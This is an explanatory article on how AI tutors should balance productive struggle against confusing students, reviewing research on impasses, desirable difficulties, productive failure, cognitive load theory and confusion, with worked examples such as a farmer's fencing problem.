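# How should AI tutors balance productive difficulty against confusing students?

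## What choice does a tutor face when a student is stuck?

An AI tutor is a computer program that works through problems with one learner at a time and responds to what the learner does. Researchers have built such programs for about forty years. The older ones follow rules that their developers wrote for a single subject, such as algebra. Most of the newer ones are LLM tutors, which run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and converse in ordinary language. Many times in a session, both kinds of tutor must decide whether to give help or hold it back when a student makes a mistake or gets stuck.

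### One wrong equation, four replies

A farmer has 200 feet of fence for a rectangular field beside a straight river, and the side along the river needs no fence. The student has to write an equation for the field's dimensions, x and y. If x is the field's length along the river and y is its depth back from the bank, the fence covers one x and two ys, so x + 2y = 200. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) used this problem to screen adults for a tutoring experiment. The study excluded the 470 people who solved it and continued until 400 who had failed it finished, so it is a fair example of a problem that adults get stuck on.

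Suppose a student writes 2x + 2y = 200 for a field that needs no fence along the river, counting all four sides instead of three. The tutor could reply "x + 2y = 200". This is quick, and the student can compare the two equations to find the difference. Some students want this kind of help. In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026) studied Chinese pupils preparing for the Zhongkao, the exam at the end of junior high school, and gave 12 of them an AI tutor for 12 days. Under time pressure, the pupils resisted long question-and-answer dialogue and used the final answer to find where their own work had gone wrong. The evidence comes from usage logs, observations and interviews, so it explains why pupils ask for answers but doesn't show how much they learn from them. The obvious risk is that a student copies the correct equation without understanding why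 one x is gone, and makes the same mistake next week.

An explanation would tell the student that the river serves as one side, so the fence has to cover only the other three. This is the right reply for a student who lacks the idea altogether. But it also lets students read reasoning they might have done themselves, and if the explanation is general, they still have to work out which part applies to their mistake. An LLM can tailor the explanation to the mistake, but in the experiment by Asher and colleagues, neither general nor tailored explanations reliably beat showing people the correct equation.

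A tutor can give a hint ("one side of the rectangle needs no fence") that points out what the student missed and leaves the algebra to them. Choosing how specific to make a hint is hard. "Read the problem again" is too vague to help a student who has already read it twice, while the hint about the unfenced side gives most students nearly the answer.

Or the tutor could ask which sides the farmer will have to fence. Now the student has to do the reasoning, and the tutor learns something it could not tell from the wrong equation. In Socratic tutoring, the tutor keeps asking such questions until the student reaches the answer. One participant in the same experiment had to enclose a dog yard using 500 feet of fence, with a 10-foot gate in one side, and wrote x + 2y = 500, as if the gate took up the whole side. The LLM tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant gave 2x +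 2y. It asked what the gate changed, and the participant again left out a whole x. It then asked whether the gate filled the side or only ten feet of it, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, which is correct.

That took three questions, when the tutor could have given the answer in one line. People in the Socratic group spent 13.3 minutes on three practice problems, compared with about 7 minutes in the other groups. A student who can't answer the tutor's question is then stuck on both that question and the original problem, which is a bigger worry than the extra time.

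### Impasses and the assistance dilemma

Researchers say a student has reached an impasse when what they know does not yield a correct next step. The standard evidence that impasses matter comes from human tutoring. In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) recorded two experienced tutors helping 42 university students with five physics problems, over three or four hours each. The students took the same test before and after. Because transcripts don't directly show what students know, the researchers counted an impasse whenever a student got stuck, made an error, or took the right step while expressing doubt.

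They then looked at what had happened in the tutoring when a physics principle came up that the student had missed on the first test. Students got the principle right on the second test in 33 of the 62 cases where they had reached an impasse, 3 of the 14 where the tutor had applied the principle before they could try, and 2 of the 19 where they had applied it correctly and without hesitation.

The gap is large, but students weren't randomly assigned to reach impasses. Most of the cases in which students didn't get stuck involved one principle, in a problem whose wording nearly told them what to do, so some of those students probably guessed right without understanding. The figures do support a modest policy of letting the student try first, since a tutor who takes the step for a student doesn't find out whether the student can do it.

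VanLehn and colleagues found that students seldom learned without an impasse, whatever the tutor explained. When students did reach an impasse, explanations were associated with learning for some principles but not others. The researchers also tested directly whether explanations work best after an impasse, using the two principles where impasses occurred only some of the time. They found no sign that students who got an explanation after an impasse did better than students who got none, but they had few cases and may have missed a real effect. Later papers often cite this study as showing that a tutor's explanations work best after an impasse, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

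The content of the explanation also seemed to matter. For one equation of motion, none of the 8 students whose tutor derived it mathematically learned it, compared with half of the 14 whose tutor skipped the derivation. The researchers suggested that tutors ask more and tell less, but added that considerably more research was needed.

If impasses are useful, a tutor should not rush to end them, but a student who never gets past an impasse learns nothing from it. The learning scientists Koedinger and Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. A tutor has to decide when to give information and when to withhold it, and either choice can do harm. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), help that comes too early takes away the struggle from which the student might have learned. When help comes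 too late, students get frustrated and may start wheel-spinning, which means practising a skill at length without mastering it, and some students leave.

The tutor faces a dilemma because the right amount of help depends on what the student understands, which the tutor cannot see. Two students may both write 2x + 2y = 200. One understands perimeters but forgot that the side along the river needs no fence. The other memorised "two x plus two y" as a formula for rectangles and doesn't know that the terms stand for lengths of fence. A small hint would be enough for the first student. The second could answer many questions about the river without making progress, and would be better off with an explanation or a drawing.

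### Doing well now and knowing it later

Too much help is also harder to notice than too little, because the student still finishes the exercise correctly and on time. A student who gets too little help complains, stalls or logs off.

Psychologists therefore separate performance from learning. *Learning versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can measure during or right after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that helps someone remember and use the material later. Performance is often a poor guide to learning. In a 1930 experiment the paper describes, rats wandered a maze for ten days without finding food, and they made as many errors as rats that were never fed there. When the experimenters put food in the goal box on the eleventh day, the rats' errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had been fed there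 all along. The rats had already learned the maze, although their earlier performance hadn't shown it.

With AI help, the mismatch tends to run the other way, and students perform well but learn little. The *Digital Education Outlook* (OECD, 2026) describes several studies in which students with a general-purpose chatbot produced better work than their classmates. In exams without the chatbot, the advantage disappeared and sometimes reversed. Psychologists also know of conditions that make practice go worse but memory last longer, called desirable difficulties, which the next section explains. The measure that counts for a tutor is therefore a test that students take without it, ideally some time after practice.

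Researchers usually report the result of such a test as an effect size, in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the formula is

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other group) ÷ standard deviation.

In the fencing experiment, people who had practised with the Socratic tutor scored 9 percentage points higher than people who had read explanations, on questions close to what they had practised. Scores on those questions had a standard deviation of about 37 points, so the difference was about 0.24 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of the explanation group to about the 59th.

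Whether that is large depends on the benchmark. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, counts effects of 0.20 SD or more as large. Textbooks long called 0.2 SD small, following conventions that the statistician Jacob Cohen drew from a handful of laboratory experiments in the 1960s, but Kraft argues that this standard is far too demanding for education. The median effect in nearly 750 randomised trials was 0.1 SD, according to a summary of his paper by the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

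Effect sizes also depend on the type of test and when it is given. Kraft notes that tests researchers write to match their own teaching often show effects two to four times larger than broad standardised tests, and that effects tend to be larger when measured straight after a programme than months later. The fencing questions were harder versions of the practice problems, and people answered them within minutes. An effect of 0.24 SD on such a test means much less than 0.24 SD on a state exam at the end of the year.

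### How developers steer a tutor

The designers of a rule-based tutor decide in advance how much help it will give. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes ten years of building such programs for geometry, algebra and the programming language LISP. The researchers first wrote a model of how students solve the problems, as a set of if-then rules, and then built the tutor around it. The program compares each step the student takes with the steps the rules allow. If the student makes a mistake or asks for help, it shows a hint from a list for that step, and further requests bring up more specific hints. For the farmer's field, the list might begin with "work out which sides need fence", go on to "the river side needs none", and end with the equation itself.

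A tutor that follows a list of prewritten responses is predictable, because anyone can read the list and know what a student will see. It is also laborious to build, since developers have to foresee students' mistakes and write a response to each, and it has no useful response to a mistake they did not foresee.

An LLM tutor can respond to almost any mistake in any wording, and its developers steer it mostly through the system prompt, plain-language instructions that the model receives before the student's first message. The chemistry tutor that Ahtisham and colleagues studied ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a prompt in five parts. The first two gave the model a role (a problem-solving coach) and objectives, such as helping students build their own plan. The third set rules of behaviour, which were to never solve the problem, ask one question at a time, write at most three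 sentences, never praise wrong answers, and give more specific hints after an error. The fourth contained the problem, with four scripted questions and their correct answers. The fifth covered what to do when a student demanded the answer or went off topic.

"Never solve the problem" is a guardrail, an instruction or filter that stops a tutor from doing something. To test the effect of the instructions, the researchers replayed 150 impasses from real sessions to three versions of the tutor. A baseline version gave the answer in 50.7% of its replies. A version with a rule against direct answers asked a follow-up question every time, whatever the student's trouble was. The version with the full prompt varied its replies with the situation. The rule alone avoided one failure of the assistance dilemma, giving too much help, but risked the other, giving too little. Even the full prompt gives less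 control than a list of hints. In the old programs, the software moved down the list to the last hint, whereas the chemistry tutor's move to more specific help depended on one sentence that the model might not follow.

The baseline version tends to give answers because of how it was trained. Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by having people compare pairs of replies and adjusting the model towards the kind people prefer. People generally prefer a reply that answers their question, and the comparison doesn't measure whether they could answer the next one alone. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) attributes two common faults of LLM tutors to training for general-purpose helpfulness: they reveal solutions too early and fail to diagnose misconceptions.

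Developers can also change how they train a tutor. Google trained LearnLM on human preferences about teaching so that it would follow a teacher's or developer's instructions more closely over a long conversation. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a similar idea on a smaller scale. People compared pairs of tutoring replies, and the researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply people would choose. Its predictions were more accurate than those of general-purpose models of the same type, and developers can use its scores to train a tutor.

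Both methods still depend on someone's opinion of what good teaching looks like in writing. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) makes this criticism of LearnLM, whose evaluation centres on expert judgement and does not directly test whether the model can estimate what a student knows. A tutor needs that estimate to tell the forgetful student from the one with the memorised formula. Training models on conversations between students and tutors can also make them worse at facts, reasoning and common sense, according to 2024 work cited in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field. A model may therefore learn to ask questions like a tutor while getting worse at judging whether the student's reply is right.

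## When does difficulty make learning last?

In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down during practice but improve what they can remember or use later. One example is studying in several short sessions instead of one long one. For AI tutors, this means that a student who makes more mistakes during a session may be learning more. But the idea can also be used to excuse an unhelpful tutor, so designers need to understand why difficulty can help.

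### Storage strength and retrieval strength

In an explanation published in 1992, Robert and Elizabeth Bjork assume that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well someone has learned a thing and connected it to other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily they can recall it right now. Bjork and Bjork give everyday examples in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*. An address where you lived for years is high in both strengths. The address of a shop you first visited this morning is easy to recall for the rest of the day but barely stored. The name of your best friend at primary school is well stored but may be hard to recall. A remark from a lecture you didn't follow is low in both strengths.

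On this theory, storage strength never falls, while retrieval strength drops as time passes and surroundings change. Studying or recalling something raises both, by amounts that depend on their current levels. Storage strength rises less when retrieval strength is already high. A student who solves ten equations of the same kind in a row gains little lasting learning from the tenth, because the method is still fresh, but would gain much more by solving it a week later, after half forgetting the method. Forgetting a little therefore makes the next practice session more useful. The Bjorks also assume that successfully recalling something strengthens the memory more than rereading it.

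Researchers can't observe storage strength, so they infer it from what people remember after a delay or how fast they relearn. The theory explains why a tutor should wait before returning to a topic, but it doesn't specify whether the wait should be two days or two weeks.

### Spacing, interleaving, retrieval and generation

Spacing means spreading practice on one skill over time. *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer and Hartwig, 2023) describes an experiment by Lyle and colleagues in a university pre-calculus course. Two groups worked the same problems, but one followed the usual schedule while the other spread its practice on each skill over three weekly sessions. The second group scored significantly higher on the final exam and on another exam four weeks later.

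Interleaving means mixing different kinds of problem, so that the method for one problem usually doesn't work on the next. This spaces out each kind of problem and makes students choose a method. Suppose a bug crawls 24 cm east and then 7 cm north, and a student has to find how far it is from its starting point. The answer is √(24² + 7²) = 25 cm, but the word "triangle" isn't in the problem, so the hard part is seeing that Pythagoras' theorem applies. On a worksheet full of Pythagoras problems, students already know which method to use.

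Rohrer and three colleagues tested interleaving in 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida, with 787 students. For four months, each class was randomly assigned worksheets that either mostly mixed problem types or mostly grouped them, with the same problems in a different order. All the classes then did the same review and took an unannounced test a month later. The mixed-practice classes scored 61% and the others 38%, a very large difference for a school trial (0.83 SD, according to the funder's project record, IES's *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*).

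A larger trial has so far found a much smaller benefit. In *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Matlen reports preliminary results from 813 students in 51 classes across eight US school districts, who did their assignments on an online platform over a full year. Four weeks after the last assignment, the interleaved classes scored 0.18 SD higher, just short of statistical significance. Researchers helped write the test in both trials, so the type of test probably doesn't explain the smaller effect. Results from one more group of students are still to come. Until then, 0.18 is the safer figure to use when designing a tutor with interleaved practice, because this trial delivered practice through software, as a tutor would, and covered a wider range of schools.

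Retrieval practice means recalling material instead of looking at it again. In an experiment reported in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), some students studied a prose passage in four periods, while others studied it once and then wrote down all they could remember three times, without feedback. Five minutes later, the students who had only studied recalled more of the passage, 83% against 71%. After a week, the students who had practised recalling it remembered more, 61% against 40%. If anything, the comparison favoured restudying, because people who restudy see the whole text again, while people who take a test revisit only what they can recall, which was about 70% in these experiments (*Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect*, 2018).

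Generation means producing an answer before seeing one. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Struggle First, Prompt Later*, tried a version of this with ChatGPT in a university statistics course. The students had learned a simple form of the chi-square test, which compares the counts in different categories with the expected counts. They then got a problem that needed a more complex form they hadn't learned. Some could ask ChatGPT straight away, while others first had to answer questions about the problem on their own. On a test at the end of the session, the students who tried first averaged 91.9, and those who could ask ChatGPT straight away averaged 78.6.

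The gap of about 1.5 SD is hard to believe as an estimate of the effect of trying first. The analysis included only 60 students and excluded those who skipped the initial questions, which may have left a more diligent group. The test was also in the same session, so it can't show whether the learning lasted. *The Science of Learning and the Learning of Science* (Bjork and Linn, 2006) describes an online lesson on which planets could support life. Some prompts asked students to combine what they had read about a planet's mass with its distance from its sun. Students who got these prompts did worse during the lesson than students who got prompts about one topic at a time, but better on new questions 48 hours later. Bjork and Linn also found that spacing and interleaving sometimes made it harder for students to work out general principles, because science lessons build on what came just before.

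### When a difficulty is undesirable

The Bjorks have repeatedly had to remind people that not all difficulties are desirable. According to *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020), a difficulty becomes undesirable if learners lack the background knowledge or skills to respond to it successfully. Robert Bjork also warns in his encyclopedia entry, *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, that many, perhaps most, of the difficulties one could create for learners are undesirable.

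The same question can therefore help one student and waste another's time. Asking a student to recall last week's rule about perimeters is useful if they learned it and have started to forget it, but a student who missed the lesson has nothing to retrieve.

Learners can respond successfully without getting the right answer, though. The Bjorks say it may be enough for them to recall relevant parts of what they know, which can make the explanation that follows more useful. The statistics students couldn't have solved their problem fully before they opened ChatGPT, but they knew enough about chi-square tests to make a sensible start.

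### Why learners prefer easier practice

People tend to judge how much they are learning by how smoothly practice is going. In one experiment from the Bjorks' laboratory, people learned categories better when the examples were interleaved, but believed that grouping them by category had worked better. Most still believed this after the researchers warned them that grouped practice feels deceptively easy and told them that 90% of people learn more from interleaving.

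The mistake is understandable because the method is always fresh in mind during grouped practice, and it's easy to confuse that with knowing when to use it. Rereading can mislead students in a similar way, since a familiar text feels like one they understand. According to WashU's *Repeated test-taking better for retention than repeated studying, research shows*, the students in Roediger and Karpicke's research who only restudied were sure they knew the material well, but they did worse on the delayed test.

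Most students also have little experience of practice that mixes methods. Rohrer and Hartwig report that in six popular American seventh-grade maths textbooks, 55% to 86% of practice problems needed the same method as the problem before. A tutor that lets students choose their own practice, or adapts to what they say they like, is therefore likely to give them too much of this easier, single-method practice.

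### Productive failure

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, argues that problems on a concept students have never met, which the Bjorks' limit might seem to rule out, can prepare them to learn the concept if someone teaches it afterwards. In this design, which he calls productive failure, students first attempt a problem they almost certainly can't solve. The teacher then compares their attempts and explains the standard solution.

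Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, describe a lesson on standard deviation. Students see how many goals three football strikers scored in each of 20 years and have to invent a formula for the most consistent player. Kapur chose the numbers so that all three strikers average 14 goals a year, with a worst year of 9 and a best year of 19. Students who compare averages, or subtract each player's worst year from his best, get a three-way tie. They can see for themselves that these ideas don't work, and they start looking at how the goals are distributed.

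The solution that the teacher eventually explains is

standard deviation = √(sum of (each year's goals − average)² ÷ number of years).

It comes to about 2.4 for Dave Backhand, 2.6 for Mike Arwen and 3.4 for Ivan Right, so Backhand is the most consistent.

Kapur tried the lesson with 133 students aged 14 and 15 in Singapore. Some classes spent 40 minutes on the strikers before any teaching, while others learned the formula first and then solved the same problem. The groups that tried first produced six solutions on average, but none of them found the standard deviation. On a test the next day, they still did better on questions about why the formula works and on problems that required adapting it. The two sets of classes were equally good at calculating. Kapur compared existing classes instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes may have contributed.

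A 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons of problem solving before instruction with instruction first, covering more than 12,000 participants. On tests of understanding and transfer, students who attempted problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations (SD) higher than those who had instruction first (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The two groups were practically equal at carrying out procedures (−0.03 SD). The advantage was larger, up to 0.58 SD, in studies that followed Kapur's design closely, for example by building the instruction on students' own solutions. Pupils in grades two to five did slightly better with instruction first, as did people learning general skills such as how to design a fair experiment.

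The average warrants some caution. Sinha and Kapur looked for studies among articles that cited Kapur's papers, so they could have missed relevant work by researchers outside that debate. The studies that followed his design most closely were also mostly less controlled. Studies with random assignment met 32% of the design criteria on average, compared with 77% for the rest, so it is hard to tell how much of the larger effect comes from the design. Kapur and Roll call 0.58 SD about three times what a good teacher achieves in a year, but that is misleading if it compares tests on a single topic with tests of a whole year's work.

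Kapur and Roll suggest using the method for three to five central ideas in a semester, not for every lesson, and they stress that the instruction afterwards is essential. A tutor that lets a student fail and then moves on to the next problem leaves out that instruction.

### The case for showing students first

Cognitive load theorists think beginners should usually see how to solve a problem before they try one. John Sweller developed the theory, and its other leading proponents include Slava Kalyuga and Paul Kirschner. The theory is based on the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. People can handle only about four new pieces of information at once, and fewer if they have to relate the pieces to each other.

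In the farmer's field example from the previous section, a beginner has to keep track of two dimensions, the side that needs no fence, how many times each dimension counts, and the total length of fence. Someone who has solved many perimeter problems recognises all of this as one familiar arrangement. The beginner is also looking for a method and may have no capacity left to notice why it works, so they might not learn much even if they find the answer by trial and error.

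A worked example shows each step of a solution, so students don't have to search for it themselves. In 2006 Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark argued on these grounds that beginners learn more from full guidance than from discovering things with little help. Their argument is stronger against leaving students to work everything out than against productive failure, which always includes instruction.

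Guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful as they learn more, which Kalyuga and others call the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows how to solve a problem has to check each step of a worked example against their own method, which takes effort and teaches them nothing. Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* cites a study in which readers had to move back and forth between a complex text and a second text explaining it. The second text hindered readers who knew the subject.

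A recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, described in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more when they had more help, while students who knew more did better with less. A tutor should therefore adjust how much help it gives during a course, and perhaps even during a session.

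### What happens when the two theories compete

Cognitive load theorists and supporters of productive failure both want students to get clear instruction at some point, but they disagree about whether beginners should try a problem before getting it. Cognitive load theorists expect trying a problem first to overload beginners and to become more useful as students gain knowledge, while supporters of productive failure expect it to help at every level.

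*Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?* (He, Fiorella and Lemons, 2025) tested these predictions with the same biochemistry lesson in two university courses. Students had to predict how changes to a protein would affect the weak attractions between its parts. Within each course, the researchers randomly assigned students to watch 26 minutes of instructional video either before or after spending 25 minutes on a problem. A few days later, everyone took a 24-point test with three problems similar to those in the lesson.

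| Students | Cognitive load theory predicted | Productive failure predicted | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 367 in introductory biology, with less prior knowledge | Instruction first | Problem first | Problem first, 6.3 points to 5.1 |
| 138 in biochemistry, with more prior knowledge | Problem first | Problem first | Instruction first, 10.7 points to 9.5 |

The biology students' results contradicted cognitive load theory, and the biochemistry students' results contradicted both predictions. He and colleagues suggest that the biochemistry students still knew too little about this kind of problem to count as experts, and so still needed instruction first. But the biology students knew even less, and they did better when instruction came later. The order made no significant difference on problems that looked unlike the ones in the lesson, where productive failure should have helped most.

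The differences were also modest, roughly 0.3 SD in biology and 0.25 SD in biochemistry. Students who started with the problem watched the video closer to the test, which may have given them a small advantage in both courses. The students in the two courses differed in more than their knowledge of the topic, so the experiment can't show that knowledge caused the reversal.

The evidence for cognitive load theory is stronger among younger children. Ashman and colleagues (2020) asked Australian pupils of about ten to calculate which light bulbs used energy most efficiently. The pupils either worked on problems alone for 15 minutes before a lesson or did the same problems after it. Those who had the lesson first did better on similar problems, by a little over half a standard deviation. When the researchers added another step to the calculation, pupils who had the lesson first also did better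 on unfamiliar problems.

These results suggest that a tutor's default should depend on the student and the material. For teenagers and university students learning a central idea in maths or science, a short attempt at a problem before the explanation is worth trying. Young children, and anyone learning a procedure with many connected steps, should probably see a worked example first. The evidence is much too mixed to justify a tutor that always withholds explanations from beginners or always explains first.

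### Three questions to ask about a difficulty

Before making a task harder, the designer of an AI tutor can ask what mental work the difficulty will cause, whether this student can do that work, and whether the difficulty will then be resolved.

When the tutor asks which sides of the farmer's field need a fence, the student has to connect the equation to the field, which is what the problem is meant to teach. A vague hint or a confusingly worded question isn't useful just because the student finds it hard. The hint may only make the student reread, and the question makes the student work on the wording.

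It is harder to judge whether the student can do the work, since the same wrong equation can come from a slip or from a formula learned by rote. An attempt that contains a relevant idea, even if the answer is wrong, is a better sign than a blank or a random guess.

The resolution can be the student's own correct answer, a comparison with a worked solution, or an explanation. Roediger and Karpicke's students benefited from retrieval without any feedback, but they had just read the passage and could recall most of it. When students fail at a problem, however, Rohrer and Hartwig advise showing them the solution soon afterward, perhaps no later than the next school day, because a practice problem does little good if they never understand how to solve it. A tutor can do this within minutes, so it has little reason to end a session while the student still believes that the farmer needs a fence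 along the river.

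## When does confusion lead to learning, and when to giving up?

Psychologists use "confusion" to mean what people feel when new information doesn't fit what they already know. Students usually feel it when they find out that an answer is wrong but can't yet see why. It is unpleasant but normal in hard lessons. In 50 hours of sessions with expert human tutors, confusion made up a third of all the emotions researchers recorded (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014, *Confusion*). A tutor that leaves more of the thinking to students will confuse them more often, and while some will resolve their confusion, others will give up.

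### The zone of optimal confusion

D'Mello and Graesser did much of their research with AutoTutor, a program that predates today's LLMs. It asks questions in ordinary language and responds to students' answers. In one study, observers noted the emotional states of 34 AutoTutor users every five minutes. Confusion was the only state that predicted how much people learned.

Their explanation starts with a discrepancy, meaning something that clashes with what a student believes. Take the student who thinks the farmer's fence must satisfy 2x + 2y = 200. The tutor asks her to draw a field 60 feet long and 40 feet deep, which by her equation uses all 200 feet. But the three sides that need a fence add up to 60 + 40 + 40 = 140 feet, so the farmer has 60 feet left over. What happens next depends on how large the discrepancy seems to her and how long her confusion lasts:

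1. Below a lower threshold, Ta, she doesn't notice the discrepancy and isn't confused.
2. Between Ta and an upper threshold, Tb, she is moderately confused. Above Tb she is bewildered.
3. If she turns her attention to something else, the confusion fades before it has lasted for a time Da, and she has done no work on it.
4. If the confusion lasts longer than Da, she has started looking for its cause.
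5. If she can't find the cause and the confusion lasts for a longer time, Db, she risks becoming frustrated.
6. After a still longer time, Dc, the frustration persists, and she may get bored and give up.

D'Mello and Graesser call the useful range the zone of optimal confusion:

Ta ≤ discrepancy < Tb, and Da < duration < Db.

D'Mello and Graesser gave no values for the model's thresholds or durations. They left the fitting to future work and expected the values to depend on both the learner and the material. A tutor therefore can't use the model to get a specific rule, such as stepping in after 40 seconds or three wrong answers.

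AutoTutor users tended to move back and forth between engagement and confusion, confusion and frustration, and frustration and boredom. In another study, people read about devices such as doorbells and then tried to work out why one had broken. Those whose confusion rose, held steady and then fell did better on a later comprehension test than those whose confusion kept rising slowly. This fits the view of Ahtisham and colleagues that an impasse is productive only if the student resolves it. However, the people who did better may have understood the devices better to begin with, which would also have made the fault easier to find.

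### Confusing students on purpose

*Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014) describes two experiments that tried to confuse students. The students discussed scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some discussions the characters contradicted each other, or both gave the same wrong opinion, and the student had to decide what was right. D'Mello and Graesser report that students learned substantially more from the contradictory discussions than from ones in which both characters were right, but only if the contradiction had confused them. Otherwise the two kinds of discussion worked equally well.

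*Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning* (Lehman and Graesser, 2014) repeated the experiment with two student characters, Mary and Chris, and gave more detailed results. Each of 32 undergraduates had four discussions. One was about a study in which people who took a diet pill lost ten pounds in a month and people who took nothing lost no weight. The study was flawed because the comparison group should have taken a dummy pill. Chris saw no need to change the comparison group, Mary disagreed, and the undergraduate had to choose between them. The undergraduates then read an explanation, and after all four discussions they looked for the same kinds of flaw in new studies.

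The researchers also had the students watch recordings of themselves and say how they had felt. They used these ratings to divide the discussions into less confused and more confused cases. The table gives the share of cases in which students later spotted the flaw in a similar study.

| What the characters said | Less confused | More confused |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 57% | 27% |
| Mary right, Chris wrong | 53% | 65% |
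| Chris right, Mary wrong | 47% | 60% |
| Both wrong | 50% | 22% |

Among the more confused cases, the odds of spotting the flaw were five to six times higher when the characters disagreed than when both were right. But the group that heard two correct opinions had only 11 cases, with the flaw spotted in 3 of them (27%). Those 11 students are also an odd comparison group. They heard no disagreement, so they were probably confused because they found the material hard. Students who were less confused after hearing two correct opinions scored 57%, not far below the 65% and 60% of those whom the disagreements confused.

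Lehman and Graesser found no significant difference between the four conditions across all students. They also found no benefit on studies that differed more from the ones in the discussions. As in the earlier experiments, contradictions seem to help only students who notice them and are bothered by them. This experiment doesn't give a trustworthy estimate of how much the contradictions help.

The researchers corrected all of the characters' false statements. They did so during the discussions in the experiments with a tutor character, but Lehman and Graesser waited until after the final test. A later section discusses whether a tutor should ever tell students something false.

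*Who Benefits from Confusion Induction during Learning?* (Lehman, D'Mello and Graesser, 2013) describes a companion experiment that used false feedback with 167 undergraduates. A tutor character told some students "No, that's not right" after a correct answer and told others they were right after a wrong one, then corrected the false feedback at the end of each discussion. Since 80% had been confident in their answers, being told the opposite was a surprise. According to D'Mello and Graesser, students whose right answers were marked wrong spent longer on the explanation that followed. They also learned more than students who got accurate feedback, though again only if they reported confusion.

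The benefit may go mainly to strong students. Lehman and colleagues grouped 156 of the participants by ability and by drive, which included traits like interest and persistence. After the tutor marked a right answer wrong, students high in both later spotted the flaw in a similar study 54% of the time, compared with 27% for students low in both. The groups didn't differ significantly after accurate feedback, so false feedback could widen the gap between them. Many users of AI tutors are low achievers, poorly motivated or at risk of dropping out, and D'Mello and Graesser don't advocate deliberately confusing such students.

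It is also unclear whether these results hold outside the laboratory. Aminian (2022), in a master's thesis at the University of Geneva, tested the zone of optimal confusion in an online first-aid course for university students. Students learned a lot from both a confusing version and a conventional one, with no significant difference between them.

### Why confused students often score lower

In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) expected more confused students to score better on tests, but found that they scored worse. They studied 598 American sixth-graders who had practised decimals with a rule-based tutor during a week of maths lessons. Some pupils, chosen at random, solved ordinary problems, while others got erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing a mistake that the student has to find, explain and correct.

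The researchers had no video of the pupils, so they worked from logs of what the pupils did in the program. Two people read 1,600 records, each covering one pupil's work on one problem, and marked those in which the pupil seemed to be struggling. In one, a pupil needed 15 attempts to place 134.731 on a number line. Logs like this don't show whether a pupil is confused or frustrated, so the researchers treated the two as one state, "confrustion". They trained a model on the marked records and used it to estimate confrustion in the rest.

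Pupils with more confrustion scored much lower both on a test straight after the practice (r = −0.74) and on another a week later (r = −0.73). The correlation, r, is 0 when two measures are unrelated and −1 when one falls in perfect step as the other rises. But confrustion correlated just as strongly with scores on a test taken before the practice (r = −0.74), which it can't have affected. Much of the correlation must arise because pupils who know little about decimals both struggle in practice and do badly on tests.

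Comparing pupils with the same starting score weakened the link but didn't remove it. Pupils with one SD more confrustion still scored about 0.35 SD lower a week later. This link is hard to interpret because the program relied on the number of wrong attempts more than any other clue to detect confrustion. A pupil who keeps making mistakes in practice and then makes them on the test may simply not have learned the material, whatever they felt.

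Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence about the teaching. Pupils given erroneous examples showed confrustion on an estimated 34% of problems, compared with 25% for the other group. The two groups did about equally well on the first test, but a week later the pupils given erroneous examples scored 73% and the others 68%, a difference of 0.27 SD after adjusting for starting scores. So pupils learned more from the more confusing lessons, even though the more confused pupils within each group did worse. This may be because weaker pupils are confused more often, even when harder lessons help the whole group.

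Richey and colleagues conclude that the pupils given erroneous examples seem to have learned more despite their confusion, not because of it. The experiment can't show whether this is right, because the erroneous examples differed from the ordinary problems in other ways, including having more questions that asked pupils to explain.

How long confusion lasts is supposed to show whether it is useful or harmful. Richey and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Liu and colleagues, which linked brief confusion or frustration to better results and long spells to worse ones. Longer spells also went with lower scores among the sixth-graders. But pupils with longer spells had already scored lower before they started (r = −0.52), so a long spell may mostly be a sign that a pupil needed more teaching.

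The researchers also couldn't tell from the logs how a spell of confusion ended. They measured confusion over whole problems, and the tutor made pupils correct every mistake before moving on. So a pupil who worked out what was wrong could leave a similar record to one who guessed until the program accepted the answer. In D'Mello and Graesser's theory, the first pupil should learn much more than the second. It would therefore be more useful for developers to check whether students who were confused can now explain the step or solve a similar problem than to try to raise or lower the total amount of confusion.

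### How a tutor can tell that a student is confused

Students rarely told AutoTutor that they were confused. D'Mello and Graesser searched 1,167 replies from 28 tutoring sessions and found a single "I'm confused", although videos of the sessions showed plenty of emotion. Transcripts of 50 sessions with human tutors gave a similar result.

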